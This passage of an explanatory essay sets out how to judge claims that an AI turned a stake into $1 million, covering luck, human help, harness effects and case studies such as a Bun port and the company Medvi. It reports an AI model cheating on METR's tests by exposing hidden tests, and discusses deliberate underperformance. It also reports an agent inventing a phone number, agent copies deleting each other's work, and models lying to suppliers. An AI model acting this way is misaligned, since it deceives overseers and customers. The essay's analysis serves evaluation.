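| Anthropic | 11 | $1,013 | $203 | $95 | $503 |
| OpenAI | 0 | $447 | $89 | $18 | $254 |
| Google | 1 | $1,282 | $256 | $130 | $311 |

OpenAI's model is ahead on profit, even though it was the only one that had sold nothing. It lost the least because it spent the least. An agent that spent no money would have beaten all fifteen businesses, as long as doing nothing was free. Vending-Bench 2 avoids this problem by charging a daily fee. In a live contest, a tester can publish revenue and spending next to profit so that readers can distinguish caution from success.

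Claude's five businesses earned $698, or about $63 per sale, according to one of the summaries. If their loss is spending minus revenue, they spent about $1,711 and earned back 41 cents of every dollar. OpenAI's five spent $447 and earned nothing. Claude found some paying customers, which all of Bottleneck Labs' agents had failed to do a few months earlier. The two trials used different models, budgets and software, so they don't show how much of that progress came from better models.

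Two of Claude's businesses, Santa Picked Up and Rescheck Desk, had four sales each. A third, Same Day Funeral Programs, had two sales and lost $503, the largest loss of the fifteen businesses. Without it, Claude's average loss would fall from $203 to about $128. With only five businesses per developer, one bad idea can change the comparison, so the order of the three developers in early December means little.

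A loss after three days is also normal. A new business pays for its website and advertising before the first customers arrive, and a capable human founder would probably have lost money too. The early standings do rule out quick success, but they can't show whether any of the businesses will become profitable. Outdated models don't explain the losses, since GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model at the time, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #197*.

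Later readings will be more informative if they show the cost of adding one more customer. Claude's businesses had spent about $156 for each $63 sale. If the cost of adding a customer falls below the price as a business grows, the AI has found something it can expand profitably. Otherwise, extra capital will only increase the losses. Seasonal sales can mislead, because a business selling Christmas goods should do well in December and may have no customers in January.

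The million in the benchmark's name is still very far off. At $63 per sale, it would take almost 16,000 sales to bring in $1 million in revenue, and the profit would be smaller.

### Why trading is a weaker test

Testing an AI with real money is much easier in financial markets, where the tester needs no premises, suppliers or staff, every trade is recorded exactly, and the result is available within weeks. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the company Nof1 ran in autumn 2025, six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of a currency such as bitcoin.

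But trading leaves out most of what Suleyman wanted to test. An agent can trade through one API that accepts buy and sell orders. It doesn't have to invent a product, persuade customers, haggle with suppliers, deal with late deliveries or direct other AIs. Skill at trading may be valuable, but a model could trade very well and still fail at everything that went wrong in the Stockholm café.

Profits from trading are also harder to interpret. Derivatives allow leverage, which means controlling a position larger than the money put in. With tenfold leverage, a 10% price move either doubles the stake or wipes it out. An agent could turn $100,000 into $1.6 million by correctly guessing the direction of four such moves in a row. Under Suleyman's January 2026 wording, that money would qualify, which is another reason to count only profit from selling goods or services.

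### Claims that an AI has made millions

Large sums also appear in accounts of companies that use AI heavily, but they don't show that an AI has passed the test. The newsletter The Next New Thing interviewed the founder of Polsia, a service whose AI builds companies for its customers, about reaching $10 million. That figure is a run rate, which projects revenue from a recent short period over a full year. The founder acknowledged that some of the revenue, such as payments for web addresses, doesn't recur.

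Even if Polsia earns the full $10 million, the money comes from customers who pay a human founder's company for its service. Polsia could grow while every business its AI built for them lost money. Its revenue is evidence that people will pay for such a tool, but not that an AI has turned a stake into a profit.

A large budget also proves little by itself. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) describes an agent that coordinates about $500,000 of spending to build an automated biology laboratory, buying the instruments and instructing the contractors. That is five times Suleyman's stake, and completing the laboratory on budget would be strong evidence that the agent can plan. But its job is to spend the money well, and it doesn't have to earn any of it back.

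Anyone who claims that an AI has passed should be able to show the opening and closing balances of the account it controlled, its unpaid bills, the cost of running it, and a list of everything people did for it.

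## Judging a result: luck, human help and cheating

Some claims come without the records needed to check them. A viral post on X claimed that a 19-year-old Japanese student had built a trading bot with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and turned $68 into $750,000. NDTV Profit's *19-Year-Old Claims Claude Code Helped Turn $68 Into $750,000. Here's How* notes that the post included no verifiable trading records and that it was unclear whether the student had cashed in the profit. The post ended with an offer to share the setup. The newsletter Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously* asserts that Suleyman's test is "already being passed", a claim that needs the same kind of records.

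If an audited account shows that an AI turned $100,000 into $1 million, the AI may be very good at business. It may also have been lucky, had help from people, or cheated.

### What luck alone can do

Imagine an AI with no skill that can make only fair bets, meaning bets with an expected gain of zero. It starts with $100,000 and can't go into debt. Whatever it bets on, its expected wealth stays at $100,000. Let p be the chance that it finishes with at least $1 million. It can't finish below zero in the remaining cases, so its expected wealth is at least p × $1,000,000. Therefore:

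- p × $1,000,000 ≤ $100,000
- p ≤ 1/10

This covers only the final balance, and the AI might reach $1 million in March and lose it by June. So let it stop betting as soon as it reaches the target. Stopping has no expected gain or loss, so its expected wealth is still $100,000, but every run that reaches $1 million now keeps the money. The same calculation then shows that the chance of ever reaching $1 million is at most 1 in 10, however long the AI plays. The general rule is Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939:

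- chance of ever reaching m times the stake ≤ 1/m

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) says that Ville called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin because a gambler who keeps betting until he has won all the casino's money will probably lose his own first.

An AI can reach the 10% limit by putting everything on one fair bet that pays ten times the stake. It can also try to double its money three times, with a 50% chance each time, and then make a bet with an 80% chance of turning $800,000 into $1 million. The chance of winning all four bets is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, which is also 10%. A series of well-timed trades looks more skilful than one wild bet, but luck can produce it just as often. Running a shop can be a gamble too, if the whole stake is spent on one fashionable product that will either sell out at ten times its cost or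 not sell at all.

The 10% limit assumes no fees and no debt. Fees lower it because they turn fair bets into losing ones. If fees take 2% of the expected value of each bet, the four-bet strategy succeeds 9.2% of the time. Debt raises the limit. If the AI can run up $400,000 in bills that it never pays, its wealth can fall to −$400,000, and the same calculation gives a limit of 36%. An auditor therefore has to subtract unpaid bills and any money that people added during the run.

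Rising markets raise the limit as well, because buying shares then has a positive expected gain without any skill. If the best available investment should rise by 5% during the trial and the AI can't borrow, the limit is only 10.5%. Borrowing makes a much bigger difference. Browne (2016), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, studies how an investor can maximise the chance of having a given sum by a fixed date. In the textbook model of a stock market, with unlimited borrowing and no interest, the best chance of a tenfold gain in T years is:

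- Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.1) + θ × √T)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and θ is the market's expected yearly return above cash divided by its yearly volatility. If θ is 0.5, which is not unusual for shares, the best chance over six months is about 18%. An AI could have this chance just by knowing that shares tend to rise.

### Many attempts

If 20 teams with no skill each make one independent attempt, and each has up to a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can reach 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The winner may report its result honestly while the other 19 say nothing. Luck could even explain the student's $750,000. At fair odds, about one trader in 11,000 could make that much from $68, and far more than 11,000 people trade cryptocurrency.

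Repeating the test is the best protection against luck. If a system without skill has at most a 10% chance of passing one run, its chance of passing three independent runs out of three is at most 0.1³, or 0.1%. The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance, because the chance of at least three lucky passes in 20 runs can be as high as 32%.

The runs also have to be independent. If three copies of the same AI all bet that bitcoin will rise during the same month, they will win or lose together, and the chance of three passes is 10% instead of 0.1%. Giving each run a different product and starting the runs in different months makes it less likely that they all pass through the same luck.

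Results short of a pass are useful too. Ramdas and colleagues treat the factor by which a gambler multiplies their money as a measure of evidence that the odds favour them. A tester can multiply the factors from independent runs. If an AI multiplies its stake by 4, 5 and 0.5 in three such runs, the combined factor is 10, which is as strong as a single tenfold gain. If the runs may not be independent, the tester should average the factors instead. If one of the 20 teams makes its million and the other 19 lose everything, the average factor is 0.5, because together the teams turned $2 million into $1 million.

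### How much a pass should change an estimate

Suppose that before the test, an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is capable. A capable system passes 60% of the time, and a system with no skill passes 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is capable after one pass is:

- (0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.06 ÷ 0.15 = 40%

After one pass, the chance that the system is capable is only 40%, so it is still more likely to have been lucky. By the same calculation, a second pass raises the chance that it is capable to 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 80%.

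| Result | Probability that the system is capable |
|---|---|
| One failure | 5% |
| One pass and one failure | 23% |
| One pass | 40% |
| Two passes in two runs | 80% |
| Three passes in three runs | 96% |
| Developer ran it 20 times and reported only that it had passed | 11% |

The last row shows how misleading unreported failures can be. Nearly every capable system would pass at least once in 20 runs, but so would 88% of systems with no skill, so learning that a system passed at least once barely raises the probability that it is capable above the original 10%. Someone who didn't know about the other runs would wrongly conclude that the probability was 40%.

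All these figures assume that the runs are independent and that nobody helped or cheated. They also treat every system as either capable or useless, although a real system might be slightly better than chance. The 10% and 60% are invented, and the result depends heavily on the starting estimate. After one pass, someone who started at 1% should put the chance that the system is capable at only about 6%.

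### Separating skill from the market

Testers can also measure what an unskilled strategy earns. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) gave AI agents $100,000 each in replays of three periods in the US stock market, one rising, one falling and one with a crash and recovery. In 91 runs of six models, the agents' exposure to the whole market and to broad styles, such as buying recent winners, accounted for a median 78% of the return. The rest was never statistically significant. A simple trend-following rule made 19.0% in 2026, while no model averaged more than 8.1%. The models were small or mid-sized, so a frontier model might have done better.

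Wang then replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day, 1,000 times. On average, an unskilled agent should rank at the 50th percentile among these random versions, and the agents ranked at the 54th. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile, but six ranked below the 5th. A developer who published only the top seven would seem to have a talented trader. The tester of an online shop could similarly have a script pick random products from the same category, with the same budget.

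*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) reached a similar result with larger models. All ten agents earned between 11% and 29% from broad style exposures, but nine lost money through their choice of individual stocks. The exception, Claude Opus 4.7, gained 0.2% from its choices.

Replays of past markets need a further check, because the model may have read about what happened next. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked it how individual stocks had moved in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. A replay can also reveal the future if it mistimes the news. A rule for trading on company headlines earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched news to prices by date, because some of the headlines came out after the market had closed. The rule lost 0.067% per trade when each headline appeared when it was actually published and trades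 waited for the next opening.

### Counting human help

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) show how to record the help people give an agent in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They had an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 write a simple breathing-exercise app for the iPhone and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but people stepped in five times. Four were due to Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details it had received earlier.

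Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that treating the crash as an infrastructure problem was a judgement call. The program that crashed was part of the agent's harness, so a customer who bought the whole system would reasonably count the crash against it. The record should also include the roughly eight hours people had spent setting everything up.

A log of human interventions should record more than their number, because clearing fifty login checks may matter less than stopping one disastrous order. Each entry should give the time, the reason, what the person did and how much money was at stake. Two independent reviewers can then grade the entries.

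| Grade | What the person did | Example | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A formality | Signs a contract exactly as the AI directs | None |
| 2 | A repair | Restarts a crashed server | None for a claim about the model, but it counts against the whole system |
| 3 | A reminder or advice | Points out a missed deadline | The AI did not run the business alone |
| 4 | A decision | Blocks a $90,000 order | The result belongs partly to the person |

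The earlier worked specification treats any run with help of grade 3 or 4 as a total loss. But harsh penalties for help can encourage an agent to hide its problems. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent in the app experiment made one up instead of asking for one. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent they would judge it on avoidable human input, and they think this may have contributed. They discovered the invented number only when they read the logs, which is a good reason to publish logs in full.

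Human approvals are especially hard to grade. NDTV's *X User Says AI Alert Helped Him Turn Rs 11 Lakh* describes a man who said his agent woke him at 3:47 a.m. to ask if it could put $12,000 into six prediction markets. He said he typed "yes", went back to sleep and woke up $43,800 richer. Sceptics replied that screenshots prove little and that he might have shown only his best night. Even if the story is true, his power to refuse trades may have improved the result. A tester would need to see every trade the agent proposed and work out what the refused ones would have earned.

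When people and an AI work together, the tester should compare them with the same people working without it. Suppose 20 experienced sellers each run two shops, one with the AI and one without. A coin toss decides which comes first, because people learn from their first shop. If their median profit is $26,000 with the AI and $20,000 without it, the AI is useful to them. But if the AI loses $5,000 when it runs a shop alone, it still can't replace them. Crediting the AI with the full $26,000 would hide both facts.

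### What the harness adds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's best score on it was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

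| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The higher-scoring runs also cost less.

Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The second score is more useful to a business owner who plans to use those features.

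Comparing scores across harnesses causes problems. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that the official set-up understated Sol's ability because it did not retain reasoning or condense conversations.

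TNW's title goes too far, however. On the Standard harness alone, Astra scored 62.7%, eight times Sol's 7.8%, so the model clearly improved as well. Tripling Sol's score would give only about 23%.

*When Agents Trade* (2025) found that in live trading tests, the agent framework, or harness, explained more of the variation in outcomes than the model inside it. A harness may also contain business decisions that people made in advance. Wang added one rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's instructions, to keep 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain, and the share of its money in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points. The agent followed the rule reliably, but a person came up with it. A list of good suppliers or a pricing formula is the same kind of help.

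A tester can separate the model's contribution from the harness's by running the winning model in a plain harness and a weaker model in the winning harness. If the weaker model also makes $1 million, most of the credit should go to the people who built the harness. If only the original combination succeeds, the tester should credit the model and harness together and publish both.

### How to score cheating

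METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, could not get a single reliable score for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test includes over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

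METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the rule measures |
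|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How reliably the model finishes tasks honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How well it does on the attempts where it doesn't cheat |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – | How reliably it gets a passing result by any means |

A model's success rate depends on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with four honest successes, two honest failures and four cheating attempts that the checker marks as successes. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester discards those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

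METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is the best rule for an employer who needs honest work. It can underestimate ability, though, because a model that cheats might have been able to do the task properly. Discarding the attempts can inflate the score, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks it finds hard, leaving the easier ones to determine the result. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval was so wide. Counting cheating as success mixes skill at the task with skill at breaking the test. That overstates how well the model does ordinary work, but may be useful to someone who wants to know how well it can break into software.

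METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. They all depend on detecting cheating, since an undetected cheat counts as an honest success. METR also believes the wording of tasks and instructions can affect how often models cheat, so a tester should close the known loopholes, state the rules plainly and rerun the tasks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

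In a business test, a system that cheats fails outright, but the tester should still publish the profit it made, because it is important to know if an AI can make $1 million through fraud.

### What a failure proves

A failed test does not prove that an agent lacks the ability being tested. The agent may have been blocked by a login check, marked wrong by a faulty task checker, or given too small a budget. It may also have done badly on purpose, for example to avoid restrictions that a high score would trigger. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about being in a test environment, which a model would have to do to underperform strategically, but METR did not report that Sol had underperformed on purpose.

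Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were testing it, and argued that success demonstrates ability whether or not an agent knows about the test. This argument is convincing for an app, because nobody gets one into the App Store by luck. A tenfold profit could be luck, so it needs the additional checks. After a failure, the tester can try other instructions, a larger budget and a better harness before concluding that the system can't do the task.

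### A checklist

Anyone who hears that an AI has passed can ask these questions in order:

1. Has an independent auditor seen the balances, unpaid bills and cost of running the AI?
2. Did the tester publish the pass condition before the run began?
3. Did the system break the law, deceive anyone or exploit a fault in the test?
4. What did people do during the run, and what business decisions had they built into the harness?
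5. How many attempts did the developer and others make, including those they abandoned?
6. What would random choices, a simple rule or the market have earned with the same money?
7. Has the system passed again, with a different product and in different months?

The table gives the verdict, and the first row that applies decides it.

| Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Nobody has audited the records | Unverified |
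| The pass condition came after the result | An interesting profit, but not a pass |
| The system cheated | Disqualified, whatever the profit |
| The system missed the target | No pass, but its ability remains uncertain |
| People gave advice or blocked decisions | A joint success, and only a comparison with people alone shows what the AI added |
| It passed once, or the number of attempts is unknown | Promising, but possibly luck |
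| It passed every one of several independent runs | Strong evidence that this model in this harness can do this task |

The number of runs needed depends on how plausible the claim was at the start. With the pass rates in the Bayesian example, three passes are enough to raise an initial probability of 10% to more than 90%, while an initial probability of 1% requires four.

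## When one person has the capacity of an organisation

A system that passed every independent run would have shown that it can run an online shop. Suleyman drew a much larger conclusion from abilities of this kind, that individuals would start to have the power of organisations. He did not spell out the steps, but the argument seems to need three premises:

1. Organisations are powerful because they coordinate a lot of varied labour.
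2. An AI that passes the test can supply and coordinate such labour.
3. Individuals can afford this AI and control it.

If all three are true, one person gains organisation-scale capacity, the ability to do sustained, varied work that would otherwise take a staffed organisation. This is less than power, which is the ability to bring about outcomes, even when others resist. For example, someone with an AI sales team could write to every retailer in the country, but they might all refuse to buy.

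In the 80,000 Hours interview, Suleyman compared the change to social media, which let anybody reach an audience as large as a newspaper had in the 1990s. Most publishers had licences and could be held to account, while the new broadcasters often could not. The comparison supports his worry about accountability. It also shows a limit to the change, because everyone could publish but only a few people gained millions of followers.

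### What an organisation has besides labour

The first premise leaves out much of what makes an organisation powerful. A supermarket chain has capital, so it can buy a year's stock in advance and survive a bad season. It can hold leases and licences. Customers trust its name, and its buyers have known some suppliers for decades. An AI that does the work of a thousand employees provides none of this at first, though it may help its owner earn some of it over time.

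Legal standing is the easiest to get, since almost anyone can register a company. Professional licences are much harder to get. An AI might write good medical advice, but a business that sells prescription drugs still needs doctors who are allowed to prescribe them.

Human staff can also refuse instructions, which slows an organisation down but sometimes stops the owner from doing something foolish or illegal. A bookkeeper may decline to hide a payment, and may resign and tell someone if the owner insists. AI models refuse some requests too, but the developer decides which ones, and several models in the simulated vending businesses lied to suppliers without being asked to. One person with AI staff may therefore be able to do things that an organisation of the same capacity would struggle to get its employees to do.

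The premise also depends on why organisations employ people. An owner who needs advertisements can hire a copywriter, which means paying wages and supervising someone every day. The owner can also buy the work from an agency, but then has to find one, agree a price and check what arrives for each job. A firm tends to employ people where supervising them is cheaper than repeatedly buying the same work from outside.

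AI could lower both costs. If directing AI workers costs less, an owner can keep more of the work inside the business. If AI agents can also find suppliers and negotiate with them well, the owner can buy more from outside. The business has fewer employees in both cases, but an AI worker inside it follows the owner's instructions, while an outside supplier can raise its prices or stop supplying the business. Headcount is therefore a poor measure of what an owner can do alone.

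### How to measure the capacity

A judge could use four measures instead, and compare the person who has the AI with a staffed company that does similar work.

- **Staff replaced.** Count the full-time workers the comparison company needs, then subtract all the human labour the AI's owner still uses, including the owner's own time and any contractors. If a 12-person company and one owner deliver the same output, and the owner works full time and buys in another one and a half people's work, the AI has replaced 9.5 people.
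- **Functions covered.** List what the comparison company does, such as purchasing, marketing, customer service, accounts and hiring, and record which of these the AI handles.
- **Time without repair.** Record how long the business runs before someone has to correct a mistake or make a decision for the AI. The graded log of human help described earlier supplies the data.
- **Accepted output.** Count only what customers pay for and keep, or what users go on using.

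The measures should be used together because each is easy to satisfy alone. Judged only by volume, an AI that writes a million advertisements has replaced a huge number of copywriters, even if nobody publishes any of them. A reasonable threshold would be that one person matches the accepted output of a ten-person company for a year, across most of its functions, with less than one other person's labour. The number ten is arbitrary, but fixing it in advance at least lets a judge decide whether a claim meets the threshold.

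### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

The best-documented case of one person directing a large amount of AI labour comes from software. Bun is a free toolkit for running programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and programmers download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the language Zig and was tired of crashes caused by mistakes in handling memory. The language Rust rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and nobody wanted to stop improving it for a year to translate them.

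Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he had Claude do it in 11 days in May:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers into a guide.
2. He tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files.
3. For every file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation. At least two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections.
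4. Further copies fixed the errors that stopped the new code from compiling, and then worked through Bun's existing tests until all of them passed.

The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once. Sumner organised them into about 50 workflows, which are automated loops of writing and checking. When something went wrong, he changed the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, about two minutes into the first full run, the copies began to hide and delete one another's unfinished work, so he forbade the commands that had caused it.

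When Sumner merged the new version on 14 May, it passed the whole test suite on all six types of computer. On one of them, the suite made almost 1.4 million individual checks. He had not skipped or deleted any tests. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same work. At Anthropic's list prices, the AI's work would have cost about $165,000, or about $55,000 per engineer-year.

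That figure comes from an employee of Anthropic, which sells the AI and has owned Bun since December 2025. But even a hostile expert accepts the main result. Kelley (2026), who created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, admits in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that he hadn't thought the technology was good enough, but says of Sumner, "But he did it".

Kelley's technical objection is that a million lines of code that no human had reviewed relied on a test suite that had failed to catch the old bugs. He is right that passing the suite cannot show that the new code is free of errors. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. In one, a line of code that had always run in Zig ran only in the Rust version that developers use for testing, not in the finished program. But the Rust compiler provides a check that the old code never had, so the suite was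 not the only protection.

Users have since accepted the result. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, which suggests that the new Bun was already running on many computers in July. Prisma, a database company, also put the new Bun into production.

The port is strong evidence for the second premise on the amount of labour, but weak evidence on its variety. All the work was software engineering, and it was unusually well defined because the old program showed what the new one should do and the tests could check it. Nobody had to find customers or decide what to build. Sumner was also an exceptional supervisor. He had written the first version of Bun by himself in a year, before such AI existed, and he still spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows. A manager who could not read the code would probably not have got the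 same result with the 64 copies.

### From code to finished product

The merged code reached ordinary users 14 weeks later, on 20 August, in *Bun 1.4* (2026), the first official release of the Rust version, which came out under the names of five people. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* fixed 202 issues, though the announcement doesn't separate faults introduced by the translation from older ones.

The port took 11 days from start to merge, about 33 times as fast as the year it would have taken three human engineers. The release came 109 days after the start, which is a little over three times as fast. The second comparison is somewhat unfair, because the release also contained many new features, and the engineers would have needed time for testing after their year of translation. Still, the AI sped up writing the code far more than it sped up everything that came afterwards.

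*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that finish a task on their own. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

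| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A developer with these tools writes 17 times as many lines of code as a developer without them, but ships only 1.3 times as many releases.

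Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, decide what goes into the product and launch it, and that person has no more time than before. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 means that AI output is a poor replacement for the human work that follows it.

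A simplified version with one stage shows how strict this limit is. Let A be the amount of AI-written work that reaches a reviewer and H the reviewer's effort, both set to 1 at the start. If the two matter equally, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, then:

- output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises it by 26%, which is the most that extra AI work can add. Doubling both A and H doubles the output. Under this model, a person who wants the capacity of an organisation needs an AI that also takes over the reviewing and deciding, because more of the same work would add little.

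These results don't rule out organisation-scale capacity. The estimates are averages over tools from 2022 to 2026, and few of those developers were running 64 agents at once. Counting releases also ignores their size. The Bun port consisted of 6,502 commits, excluding merges, and led to one major release. Demirer and colleagues could measure quality only indirectly, from downloads and ratings, and their data exclude software that companies build for their own use. But the study is a good reason to distrust any claim about capacity based on the amount of code, messages or completed tasks instead of products that people use.

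### A company with two employees

Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online, seems to be a much more complete example. The New York Times profiled it in April 2026, in an article The Indian Express reprinted as *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother)*. Matthew Gallagher started the company from his house in two months with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools. The only other employee is his brother. Medvi had $401 million in sales in 2025, its first full year. The New York Times saw the accounts and checked the revenue and profits. The "$1.8 billion" in its headline is projected sales for 2026, not the company's value.

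CzechCrunch's *Když k miliardovým tržbám stačí dva lidi a umělá inteligence* gives the figures for a comparison with Hims & Hers, an established competitor.

| | Medvi, 2025 | Hims & Hers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $401 million | $2.4 billion |
| Employees | 2 | 2,442 |
| Sales per employee | about $200 million | about $1 million |
| Net profit margin | 16.2% | 5.5% |

Judged by sales per employee, Gallagher and his brother look 200 times as productive as their competitor's staff. Most of that difference disappears when everyone who does the work is counted. Medvi also uses two contract engineers and seven contract account managers, and including them lowers sales to about $36 million per person. Other companies supply the doctors, process the prescriptions, and pack and post the drugs. Medvi made a profit of $65 million, so its costs were about $336 million, part of which paid for the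 labour of people outside its headcount. A fair estimate of how many staff AI replaced would have to account for them.

AI wrote Medvi's software and website, made its advertisements, answered customers and analysed the company's results. According to Jurnalul's *Cum a ridicat un tip, fratele lui și 10 AI-uri, o companie*, however, the customer service chatbot invented prices, which Gallagher honoured, and claimed that Medvi sold a hair-loss treatment when it did not. The system also forwarded customers who wanted a human to his own phone, and he received more than 1,000 calls. He later replaced online legal services with a law firm and AI accounting tools with an accounting firm. He told the New York Times that he works on Medvi almost whenever he isn't asleep, in the shower or with his children.

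His earlier company, which sold watches by subscription, grew to 60 employees and never made a profit. AI may explain part of the improvement from that company to Medvi, but so may the product, since huge numbers of people already wanted the drugs when Medvi entered the market.

The other problem with Medvi as an example is how it attracted customers. Jurnalul reports that its first website used before-and-after pictures taken from the internet, with altered faces, and a banner of media logos that implied press coverage Medvi hadn't received. Moneywise lists what the New York Times profile left out, including a class action lawsuit, a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and allegations of deepfake images and misleading advertisements. The trade publication Drug Discovery & Development also covered the warning letter, which came before the profile. Techdirt's *The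 New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* dismisses most of the story as nonsense.

Medvi replied that the FDA had sent such letters to dozens of companies, and Futurism confirmed this. That makes the warning less unusual, but it doesn't address the complaints about the advertisements. The allegations are not court findings, and the accounts the newspaper checked still show real sales. But the allegations make it hard to know how much of the revenue came from efficient AI labour and how much from claims a more cautious company would not have made. An employee in a marketing department might have objected to the altered pictures.

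Medvi multiplied its stake far more than tenfold, but it did not pass Suleyman's test, because Gallagher chose the business and made its decisions. The table compares the two cases on the four measures.

| Measure | Bun port | Medvi |
|---|---|---|
| Staff replaced | 3 engineers for a year, on Sumner's estimate | Uncertain, because partners and contractors do much of the work |
| Functions covered | Software engineering only | Software, advertising, customer service and analysis |
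| Time without repair | Sumner watched the work on most days | Short at first, with invented prices and diverted calls |
| Accepted output | In wide use, after 19 known faults | $401 million in sales, with disputed advertising |

Neither case meets the proposed threshold of matching a ten-person company across most of its functions with almost no other human labour. Bun covers too few functions, and Medvi relies too much on other companies' labour. AI-run shops come closer to covering every function, but so far they have lost money. The two cases do support the weaker claim that a skilled person with AI can do the work of a department, or can build a very large business when the remaining functions can be bought from other companies.

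### If everybody has the same capacity

Suleyman was describing what would happen if everybody had such an AI, which is a problem for his conclusion. A shop owner with the only AI sales team in town can take customers from everyone else. If every shop has one, customers get faster replies and perhaps lower prices, but no shop has an advantage. Medvi's founder may soon face this problem, since CzechCrunch notes that the company owns no unique technology and others could easily copy its model.

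Demirer and colleagues found signs of this crowding in four large software marketplaces, including the Apple and Google app stores. The number of new apps has risen broadly since mid-2025, though by very different amounts. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of apps attract almost no users. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find the good ones, and we can't tell which from the data. Demirer and colleagues also cite a study of Amazon in which the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell.

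Competition also affects the test. The first AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million might do it by finding a product nobody else sells. If ten thousand copies of the same AI then look for such products, most will find the same ones and drive one another's prices down. The AI could then fail the same test a year later even though it is just as capable. Judges should therefore report how many similar systems were selling in the same market at the time.

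But the objection applies only to purposes that involve beating a competitor. A village club that needs booking software gains just as much from its AI when every other club has one too. A swindler needs only to find enough victims, not to win a larger share of any market. Competition can remove most of the profit from organisation-scale capacity, but people can still use that capacity for good or bad purposes.

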